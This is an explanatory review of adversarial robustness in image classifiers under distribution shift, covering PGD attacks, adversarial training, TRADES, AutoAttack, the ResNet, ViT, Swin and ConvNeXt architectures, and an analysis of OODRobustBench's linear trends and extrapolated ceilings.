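# Adversarial robustness of large image classifiers under distribution shift: the effects of architecture, training method, augmentation and extra data

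## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the four architectures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. Around 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that someone who knows the network can make it answer wrongly by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that its correct answers stay the same under these alterations.

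Most work on robust classifiers tests them in-distribution, meaning on pictures of the same kind as the training pictures and under the same type of attack used in training. Neither condition is likely to hold outside the laboratory. Architecture, training method, augmentation (random alteration of the training images) and extra training data all affect robustness on the standard test, but those that help there may not help once the pictures or the attacks change. The first large benchmark to measure this dates from 2023.

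### Norms and the radius

An attacker without a limit could simply paste in a different picture, so every test fixes a budget. It caps the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original, and researchers measure that size in one of three ways:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
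- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The cap is called the radius and written ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and software usually divides them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The common l-infinity radius for large photographs is 4/255. If a pixel has red, green and blue values of 120, 200 and 64, the attacker may set red anywhere from 116 to 124, green from 196 to 204 and blue from 60 to 68. Nobody would see the difference. But a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of these values, and the attacker may shift them all at once, choosing the direction for each separately, so that thousands of tiny effects on the network's scores add up.

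The l2 and l1 norms allow quite different changes from the l-infinity norm. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tests with radii of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. Moving every value by the full 4/255 gives an l2 size of about 6.1 and an l1 size of about 2,360, far over both limits. An attacker can move only about 11% of the values by that amount within the l2 radius, and about 3% within the l1 radius. However, both radii allow larger changes to fewer values. For example, an l1 radius of 75 is enough to flip 75 values from black to white, which the l-infinity limit forbids. None of the three sets of permitted changes contains another, so robustness to one set does not guarantee robustness to the others.

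Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). In practice, a tester runs an attack and measures the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause the model to misclassify more images.

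### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights θ. The attacker computes instead how it changes with each pixel value, and moves the image in the direction that raises it:

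$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Suppose a pixel value started at 120 on the 0–255 scale, the radius is 4, the step size is 2, and earlier steps have brought the value to 123. If the gradient is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so the step takes it to 125 and the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 121. The update uses only the sign of the gradient because an l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so every value can move by the full step without reducing how far the others can move.

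An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of the full radius. PGD takes several smaller steps, often starting from a random point inside the permitted range, and recomputes the gradient at each step.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

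$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each image, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the altered ones and then makes an ordinary weight update. Each update changes the network slightly, so the trainer has to compute the attack again for the next batch.

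The inner problem has many local maxima, and PGD finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for updating the weights. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

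Their main network for photographs was a widened ResNet for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With ordinary training it reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training at radius 8/255, with seven PGD steps of size 2/255, lowered this to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Training on FGSM images alone at this radius gave no robustness to PGD, because the network fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. Network size also mattered, because a boundary between classes that stays outside a whole box around every image has to be more intricate than one that only separates the images. Small networks under PGD training sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

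### TRADES

The loss of clean accuracy led Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, to split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong with no attack at all. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary, so that an attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the notation of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the loss is

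$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image x, and x′ is the attacked version. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another) penalises any difference between the answers before and after the attack. It pushes the decision boundary away from the images, whether or not the answers there are correct. It also makes no use of the label y, so a trainer can compute it on unlabelled pictures.

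The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. With β at 0.1, it had 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy. These changed to 87.0% and 44.7% with β at 1, and to 81.7% and 50.6% with β at 5. The same kind of sweep on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the task.

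It is less clear whether the trade-off is unavoidable. The group's theoretical example uses points on a line whose true label flips at intervals of ε. An attack can fool a perfect classifier at every point, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time but no attack can make it worse. In this example, however, the attacker can reach points whose true label is different, which the radii for photographs are meant to prevent. The example therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not how much of the loss on photographs comes from that conflict.

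### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of PGD to three causes.

One cause of weak PGD attacks is the fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, and taking more hardly helps, so an attack with many steps isn't necessarily strong. Another cause is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large enough constant removes the gradient without changing any of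 the network's answers. Croce and Hein made PGD effective again on a published CIFAR-10 model just by dividing the model's scores by a constant. The remaining cause is reliance on a single method, since different attacks break different images.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
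- the same procedure on another loss, which compares the score of the true class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling has no effect, repeated for nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, and so still works where gradients are useless.

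Croce and Hein applied the ensemble, which needs no tuning, to 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack with the rescaled loss at the same radius. An adversarially trained ResNet for large photographs fell from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%. Mądry's network lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, so the conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for the kind of network it was based on, but it failed for several others.

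AutoAttack takes a lot of computing time. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers a faster substitute in two versions, MM3 and MM5. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, MM3 came close to AutoAttack's result in about 3% of the time.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard with downloadable models, made AutoAttack a common standard for comparison. Croce and colleagues rerun the evaluation themselves at fixed radii of 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for l-infinity on ImageNet. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero by construction, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image, because these designs mostly hinder the attack without making the classifier more robust. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra training data. AutoAttack is still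 a minimum test, and the leaderboard also records any lower accuracy found with an attack built for a particular model.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the cost of training

Nearly all of this research uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks normally process at 224×224 pixels. One training pass through ImageNet therefore covers about 25 times as many images as a pass through CIFAR-10, each with 49 times as many pixels.

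Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for training, because every attack step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, on top of the pass for the weight update. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that training with ten attack steps, a common choice, takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training. On ImageNet, researchers reduce this by shortening the attack. Singh and colleagues use only two steps in training, which still requires three passes per update instead of one, and some runs fail altogether. The network faces the full AutoAttack only at test time.

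Adversarial training takes so much compute that much of the literature stayed with CIFAR-10 and variants of ResNet. But CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to how architectures compare on ImageNet. Transformers, the attention-based networks described below, compete with convolutional networks on ImageNet but, as Singh and colleagues note, hardly work on CIFAR-10.

### How the four architectures process an image

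*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a convolutional network. A convolution slides the same small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. The first layer of ResNet uses a 7×7 grid that moves two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each small area, which leaves a 56×56 map. Four stages of mostly 3×3 convolutions follow, and the map shrinks between them to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while the number of features at each position grows. Each block computes a correction F(x), the residual that gives ResNet its name, and a shortcut adds the block's input to it, giving F(x) + x. These shortcuts made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet.

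The Vision Transformer (ViT) drops nearly all of this. Introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), it cuts the image into separate squares, typically of 16×16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. A 224×224 image gives 196 tokens, and this number stays the same throughout the network. In the self-attention layers that follow, each token collects information from all the others, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain, so opposite corners of the image can interact from the first layer on. Apart from the division into squares, little in the design reflects the two-dimensional structure of images, so the network has to learn it. When trained only on ImageNet without strong regularisation, ViT was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. It overtook them after training on 14 million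 to 300 million images.

Swin, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), is a transformer that brings back some design features of convolutional networks. It starts from much smaller squares of 4×4 pixels, which give a 56×56 grid of tokens. Attention among all 3,136 tokens would take a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Swin restricts attention to windows of 7×7 tokens, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 64, and shifts the windows by about half their width from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. Between stages it merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens into one, so the grid shrinks from 56×56 to 7×7, as in ResNet.

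*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. The changes included replacing the overlapping first layer with one that processes separate 4×4 squares, the 3×3 convolutions with 7×7 ones that treat each feature channel separately, and the ReLU activation function with the smoother GELU. ConvNeXt matched or beat Swin on clean ImageNet accuracy. Before changing the architecture, the group retrained the plain ResNet-50 with the longer schedule and stronger augmentation customary for transformers. That alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, more than any single architectural change that followed. Comparisons between architectures trained with different recipes are therefore hard to interpret, for robustness as well as accuracy.

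| | First layer | How positions exchange information | Grid for a 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | overlapping 7×7 convolution, then pooling | mostly 3×3 convolutions | 56×56 shrinking to 7×7 |
| ViT | separate 16×16 patches | attention over the whole image | 14×14 throughout |
| Swin | separate 4×4 patches | attention in shifting 7×7 windows | 56×56 shrinking to 7×7 |
| ConvNeXt | separate 4×4 patches | 7×7 convolutions, one channel at a time | 56×56 shrinking to 7×7 |

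The design feature in the first column is the easiest to change. Replacing the patch layer of a ViT or a ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem (a few small overlapping convolutions) adds very few weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

### Accuracy on shifted images and robustness on shifted images

In this field, "robust" can mean that a classifier withstands attacks or that it stays accurate on corrupted or unfamiliar images. Many researchers test for the second kind of robustness with blurred, noisy or foggy pictures, or with new photographs from another source, and involve no attacker. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for corrupted images, scored by average accuracy. An adversarial test on shifted images is harder, because the picture is already unfamiliar and an attacker then searches for the worst small change to it.

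*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures both and separates two kinds of shift. In a dataset shift, the test images differ from the training images but the type of attack stays the same. In a threat shift, the images are similar to the training images but the attack differs, for example by using a larger radius or another norm.

Two CIFAR-10 models tested by Li and colleagues show how much robustness to distribution shift can differ from robustness to adversarial attack. A model trained to withstand corruptions classified 83.5% of the shifted images correctly without an attack, but only 0.5% under an l-infinity attack. A large adversarially trained network classified 76.0% correctly without an attack and 44.5% under attack. This second network had scored 70.8% under attack on ordinary test images, so the dataset shift alone lowered its robust accuracy by 26 points. Such a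 drop is fairly predictable, because across hundreds of models they found a nearly linear relation between robust accuracy on ordinary images and on shifted ones.

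## A test of 706 robust models under changed images and changed attacks

That nearly linear relation comes from OODRobustBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues posted in October 2023 and published in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They tested 706 classifiers, nearly all adversarially trained, against attacks on unfamiliar images and against unfamiliar types of attack. RobustBench had already reported a similar linear relation, but only for three shifts and 39 CIFAR-10 models, all ResNets or widened ResNets. On the OODRobustBench website, Li and colleagues call that setting too narrow for reliable predictions.

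### The 23 dataset shifts and six threat shifts

Eight of the 23 dataset shifts are separate collections of pictures, four for each dataset. The ImageNet ones differ a lot in difficulty:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, gathered to reproduce the original test in all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 of the classes.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects against varied backgrounds, at varied rotations and from varied viewpoints.
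- ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures from 200 classes, chosen because a group of ResNet-50 networks got them wrong.

The changed images for CIFAR-10 come from two new samples of the original source, a set of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and a shrunken version of ImageNet-R that Li and colleagues made themselves.

The other fifteen shifts are corruptions, which a program applies to the ordinary test images of either dataset. They cover several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost and fog, and changes such as lower contrast or JPEG compression, each at five severities. In all 23 dataset shifts, the attacker perturbs the already shifted image, within the radius used in training.

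The six threat shifts use the same pictures but change the attack. For ImageNet models, one attack doubles the l-infinity radius to 8/255 and another uses the l2 norm with a radius of 1. ReColor shifts the picture's colours, changing all pixels of the same colour in the same way. StAdv moves pixels by tiny distances instead of changing their values. The last two, PPGD and LPA, are perceptual attacks, which may alter the pixels in any way as long as the picture stays close to the original in the internal features of a neural network. This distance is meant to approximate how different the two pictures look to people. Both attacks have the same limit but search for the altered picture differently.

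Each model therefore gets 86 evaluations (one ordinary test, four new collections, 75 corrupted sets and six new attacks), for a total of 60,716 across the 706 models. To save time, Li and colleagues used MM5, the faster substitute for AutoAttack, for everything except the four attacks outside the l-p norms. They also used a random sample of 5,000 images from any ImageNet collection with more than that. On RobustBench's public models, MM5 and AutoAttack generally gave results within half a point of each other, and the group used a stronger attack on the two models where they did not. This comparison used only ordinary images, so MM5 could be somewhat weaker than AutoAttack on shifted ones.

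### How the scores are averaged

The dataset-shift score is an average of two averages, one over the four new collections and one over the fifteen corruptions at all severities. Each collection therefore counts for an eighth of the score and each corruption for a thirtieth, so ImageNet-A, where almost every robust model scores close to zero under attack, counts nearly four times as much as fog. The threat-shift score is a plain average over the six attacks. Li and colleagues base the overall ranking on the mean of these two scores.

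Averaging over severities can also hide differences between models, since two models with equal averages may suit quite different conditions. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on gradually increasing changes such as snow, and the ranking of the models sometimes changed with the severity. That test involved no attacker, but there is no obvious reason why the ranking would stay fixed under attack.

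### Only 56 of the models are ImageNet models

The figure of 706 is a little misleading for anyone interested in large photographs. The collection breaks down as follows:

| Training data | Trained to withstand | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity attacks, radius 8/255 | 396 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 attacks, radius 0.5 | 239 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity attacks, radius 4/255 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10 | attacks outside the l-p norms | 10 |
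| CIFAR-10 | common corruptions | 5 |

Li and colleagues took 103 models from RobustBench and 84 from other published work, and trained the rest themselves. The models they trained are all CIFAR-10 networks. They use twenty architectures, from the old VGG and GoogLeNet designs to ConvMixer, with fifteen training set-ups planned for each architecture and norm. The CIFAR-10 results therefore cover a wide range of models, while the ImageNet results depend on whatever models other groups had released and cover only one norm and one training radius.

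### How far robustness falls on ImageNet

Averaged over the ImageNet models, robust accuracy drops by 27 points under dataset shift and by 22 points under threat shift, and the leading models lose more. Chang Liu and colleagues trained the top two models, a large Swin and a large ConvNeXt. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who developed Swin and ConvNeXt. The table compares these two models with three from Singh and colleagues and a robust ResNet-50. All figures are percentages, and "ID" (in-distribution) is the ordinary test.

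| Model | Clean, ID | Clean, dataset shift | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.92 | 45.84 | 59.82 | 23.59 | 29.88 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 44.74 | 58.76 | 23.35 | 30.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 77.00 | 44.05 | 57.82 | 23.09 | 27.98 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.30 | 44.67 | 54.90 | 21.76 | 28.98 |
| ViT-B | 72.98 | 42.38 | 48.34 | 20.43 | 26.26 |
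| ResNet-50 | 65.02 | 28.43 | 32.02 | 9.23 | 13.71 |

Under dataset shift, Swin-L's robust accuracy falls from 59.8% to 23.6%, a loss of 36 points. ResNet-50 loses only 23 points, but it starts from a lower robust accuracy. Swin-L keeps 39% of its robust accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 29%, so the better model loses proportionally less, even though it loses more points.

Swin-L loses robust accuracy on shifted images partly because it classifies only 45.8% of them correctly without an attack, and an attacked image can count as correct only if the model also gets it right without the attack. The attacks also succeed more often on shifted images, where 51% of Swin-L's correct answers survive, compared with 76% on ordinary images. If the survival rate had stayed at 76%, its robust accuracy on shifted images would have been about 35%. Improving a model's accuracy on shifted images without improving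 its survival rate would therefore recover only part of the gap.

The models' ranking changes less than their scores. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are the top two on both the ordinary test and the combined shifted score. Among the top twenty, the plain ViT-B in the table moves the most, from fourteenth place to eighth.

### A straight line, and the shifts where it fails

Li and colleagues plotted each model's robustness under shift against its ordinary robustness and fitted a straight line for each shift. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. For the ImageNet models, R² is 0.96 for the dataset-shift average and 0.93 for the threat-shift average. For CIFAR-10 models with l-infinity training, the dataset-shift figure is about 0.99. So in most cases, someone choosing between two robust models can test them on ordinary images and expect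 the more robust one to remain more robust on shifted images.

The lines for individual shifts vary much more. In the next table, the slope is how many points shifted robustness rises along the line for each extra point of ordinary robustness. The last two columns give the line's value for shifted robustness when ordinary robustness is 60%, roughly Swin-L's level, and when it is 100%.

| Dataset shift (ImageNet) | R² | Slope | Line at 60% ID | Line at 100% ID |
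|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 45% | 78% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.95 | 0.57 | 26% | 49% |
| ObjectNet | 0.90 | 0.30 | 12% | 24% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.65 | 0.02 | 1% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 0.97 | 0.81 | 49% | 81% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.80 | 32% | 64% |
| Impulse noise | 0.79 | 0.61 | 22% | 47% |
| Pixelation | 0.73 | 0.50 | 35% | 55% |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.19 | 6% | 14% |
| Fog | 0.83 | 0.12 | 4% | 8% |

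Ordinary robustness can be a poor guide to robustness under a shift because the points scatter around the line relating the two, or because that line is nearly flat. Gaussian noise has a steep line with some scatter. For fog and low contrast, the main problem is the shallow slope, since ten more points of ordinary robustness are associated with only one or two more points under the shift. ImageNet-A has both problems, and most models score near zero on it whatever their ordinary robustness.

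Some of the low R² values probably arise because the relation is curved. Li and colleagues also report the rank correlation, which is 1 whenever two scores put the models in the same order, even if the relation is not linear. It is 0.97 for fog and contrast and 0.91 for ImageNet-A, all well above the R² values. This would happen if weak models score near zero and scores rise only among the stronger ones, in which case the ranking is reliable even where a straight line fits poorly.

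Noise is different because a few kinds of model collapse under it. Li and colleagues consistently saw this in CIFAR-10 models trained with the augmentation schemes AutoAugment and IDBH. They also consistently saw it under Gaussian and shot noise in models trained with Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe for robust transformers. One of four published versions of another method collapsed too, which suggests that some detail of the training run was responsible. Li and colleagues did not find the cause. A model that will be used on noisy images therefore needs to be tested on them directly.

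Adversarial training seems to strengthen the correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on changed ones. For normally trained CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on ordinary images explains almost none of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise, while for adversarially trained models the R² is around 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarially trained models being more accurate on corrupted images, which leaves less room for models to differ.

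The group also argues on its website that the line for clean accuracy was no reason to expect a similar one for robustness, since clean and robust accuracy tend to trade off against each other. This is convincing for CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy accounts for only 12% of the variation in shifted robustness, but less so for ImageNet, where it accounts for 75%. ImageNet models that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others, so the ImageNet line may partly reflect the difference between old, small networks and new, large ones.

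### The line under unfamiliar attacks

For threat shifts, the fit depends on how closely the new attack resembles the one used in training.

| Threat shift (ImageNet) | R² | Line at 60% ID | Line at 100% ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, radius 8/255 | 0.94 | 32% | 62% |
| l2, radius 1 | 0.82 | about 72% | above 110% |
| ReColor | 0.95 | 59% | 98% |
| PPGD (perceptual) | 0.64 | 14% | 33% |
| StAdv (moved pixels) | 0.52 | 3% | 6% |
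| LPA (perceptual) | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

Swin-L's threat-shift score of 29.9% is an average of these very unequal results. The l2 attack is easier for these models to resist than the attack they trained on, because an l2 radius of 1 allows only comparatively small changes to the image. LPA fools nearly every ImageNet model on nearly every image. The average loss of 22 points therefore depends heavily on which six attacks are included, and a benchmark with two more perceptual attacks would show a much larger loss for the same models.

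A model's robustness on shifted images predicts its robustness to these attacks slightly better than its robustness on ordinary images does. For StAdv on ImageNet, the R² rises from 0.52 to 0.66, and for PPGD it rises from 0.64 to 0.69. Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of shift may have something deeper in common, but a gain of this size among 56 models is weak evidence for that.

### Adversarial effective robustness

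If shifted robustness mostly follows ordinary robustness, then almost anything that raises the ordinary score will raise the shifted score as well. To find the techniques that do more than that, Li and colleagues adapted an existing measure for clean accuracy. The adversarial effective robustness of a model f is

$$R'(f) = R_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(R_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\right)$$

where R is robust accuracy and β is the line fitted to many models. A positive value means that the model keeps more robustness under the shift than other models with the same ordinary score typically do.

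The published plot for ImageNet under dataset shift gives β a slope of 0.49 and an intercept of −5.77. Two published results are enough to reconstruct it a little more precisely. ResNet-50 has a shifted robust accuracy of 9.23% and an effective robustness of −0.53, so the line must pass through 9.23 + 0.53 = 9.76 at an ID robust accuracy of 32.02%. ConvNeXt-L with the convolutional stem has 23.09% and +0.80, so the line passes through 22.29 at 57.82%. The slope is the rise divided by the run:

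$$\frac{22.29 - 9.76}{57.82 - 32.02} = \frac{12.53}{25.80} \approx 0.486$$

Extending the line back to zero gives an intercept of about −5.8, so

$$\beta(R_{\mathrm{ID}}) \approx 0.486 \times R_{\mathrm{ID}} - 5.8$$

This line is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper in this form, but it matches the seven other published effective-robustness values for ImageNet models under dataset shift to within about 0.01. At an ordinary score of 100%, it gives 42.8% under dataset shift, which rounds to the 43% that Li and colleagues report as the ceiling. For Swin-L, the most robust model in the collection, the ordinary score is 59.82% and the line gives about 23.3%. The model scored 23.59%, almost exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is about +0.3.

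A value of +0.3 is too small to mean much. Swin-L's ID score comes from 5,000 images and has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, and its score on each shifted collection has a similar error. Some of this error cancels when models are compared, because they are all tested on the same images. Still, differences of a few tenths of a point in effective robustness are best treated as ties.

High effective robustness alone is also not a reason to choose a model. The plain ViT-B from Singh and colleagues lies about 2.7 points above the line, the largest margin among the leading twenty, but Swin-L is more robust under dataset shift, at 23.6% compared with 20.4%. Effective robustness can help researchers find techniques that might combine with a higher ordinary score, but anyone choosing between these two models for deployment should look at the raw score.

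### Two versions of the same paper

The first and final versions of the paper by Li and colleagues have nearly the same title but rather different messages. In the first abstract, they reported that extra data, data augmentation and newer architectures can improve robustness under shift. They dropped this from the final abstract, where they write that existing methods are "unlikely to achieve high OOD robustness" (OOD means out-of-distribution) and that the field needs new ones. In the final introduction, they add that most of the techniques they examined bring limited or no benefit. The University of Luxembourg's repository attaches the first version's file to its entry for the ICML paper, so a reader can easily mistake the older message for the published one.

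The two messages are compatible because the first is about raw robustness and the second is about effective robustness. For a large wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, extra generated training images raise robust accuracy under dataset shift from 35.9% to 42.8%. But they also raise robust accuracy on unshifted images by 9 points, and the fitted line predicts a gain of about 6.4 points under shift from that increase alone. Effective robustness therefore rises by less than half a point, from +0.30 to +0.74. Augmentation can move the two measures in opposite directions. One strong scheme raised a smaller network's robust accuracy under shift by 1.4 points but lowered its effective robustness by 0.8.

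The wording of the final version is somewhat too strong for architecture. In one comparison on ImageNet, replacing a ResNet-152 with a moderately larger ViT-B raised effective robustness under dataset shift by 2.8 points, out of a raw gain of 3.9. Certain training methods also reach up to 16 points above the line under unfamiliar attacks, though only on CIFAR-10. These exceptions are the "promising directions" in the final abstract. For most other techniques, a reported gain in robustness under shift probably reflects a gain in robustness in general, which a comparison with the line can check.

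### How much the ceilings can bear

Li and colleagues extend each line to 100% ordinary robustness and call the result the upper limit for existing methods. The limits under dataset shift and threat shift are 43% and 52% on ImageNet, and 66% and 52% on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity training. On ImageNet, then, even a model that withstood every permitted attack on ordinary photographs is predicted to fail under attack on more than half of the shifted ones. The corresponding line for clean accuracy, reconstructed in the same way, reaches about 66% on ImageNet, so the attacks account for a good part of the predicted failure.

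The 52% for threat shift is flawed because it averages six lines, and the line for the l2 attack rises above 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy. Capping that line at 100% lowers the average to about 50%. The correction is small, but it shows that at least one of the six relationships cannot stay linear over the whole range.

The lines must also bend at the bottom. The dataset-shift line reaches zero at an ordinary robustness of about 12% and would go negative below that. Li and colleagues fit the raw percentages, but they note that earlier studies of clean accuracy first apply a nonlinear transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The choice makes little difference in the range where there are models, but a large difference outside it. One such transformation, the probit, converts each percentage to a position on the bell curve. A curve fitted through ResNet-50 and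 Swin-L on the probit scale stays within about a point of the straight line between those two models. At an ordinary robustness of 90%, the curve gives 56% and the straight line 38%. At 100%, the curve gives 100% and the straight line 43%. The curve is no better as a forecast, because it reaches 100% only as a result of how the scale works. The ceiling therefore depends on the choice of scale and isn't a measured property of the methods.

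The most robust ImageNet model in the collection reaches 59.8%, so the 43% figure also depends on extending the line another 40 points, about as far as the whole range of models it is based on. The models at the upper end are also closely related. Chang Liu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues together trained 17 of the top 20. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025 still came from the same families, being either the large or base ConvNeXt and Swin models or built on the weights of the large ones.

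The fit is looser among the leading models as well. A line fitted to only the top twenty has an R² of 0.84, against 0.96 for the whole collection. Most of the scatter comes from eight models with ordinary robustness between 45% and 49%. Their shifted robustness ranges from 14.7% to 20.4%, although the full line predicts a difference of little more than a point. The plain ViTs are at the top of that group, and two models from Debenedetti and colleagues, whose recipe has the trouble with noise, are near the bottom. Above 50%, the models are all within a point of the line again. Extended to 100%, the top-twenty line reaches 45%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 50% if the relation is straight. The exact choice of models has little effect on this ceiling, which depends heavily on the assumption of a straight line.

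CIFAR-10 has enough models for a stricter test, so Li and colleagues repeated the fits after removing weaker models step by step. Among the stronger models, the averages generally remained predictable, but individual shifts became much less so. With only models whose clean and robust accuracy add up to at least 140, the R² for the average dataset shift was still 0.94, but R² fell from 0.86 to 0.32 for Gaussian noise, from 0.92 to 0.35 for low contrast, and from 0.83 to 0.43 for ReColor. They attribute these drops to the strong public models, which come from more varied training methods than the models they trained themselves. For l2-trained models, the fit to most unfamiliar attacks improved, because the weaker models had followed a separate line.

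Over the range that existing models cover, an extra point of ordinary robustness on ImageNet has been associated with about half a point of robustness under dataset shift, and with much less in fog or on ImageNet-A. Nothing in the results suggests that the next few points will be accompanied by much larger gains.

### Newer models and the same shifts

Robust ImageNet models now score well above the range used to fit the line. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, increased the largest model size from 200 million to a billion parameters and the training data to more than a billion images. Wu and Huang (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. If that is at the usual radius of 4/255, the straight line predicts about 29% under dataset shift for such a model, while the probit curve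 predicts about 33%. This four-point difference is large enough to measure, so running the 19 ImageNet dataset shifts on such a model would test the extrapolation.

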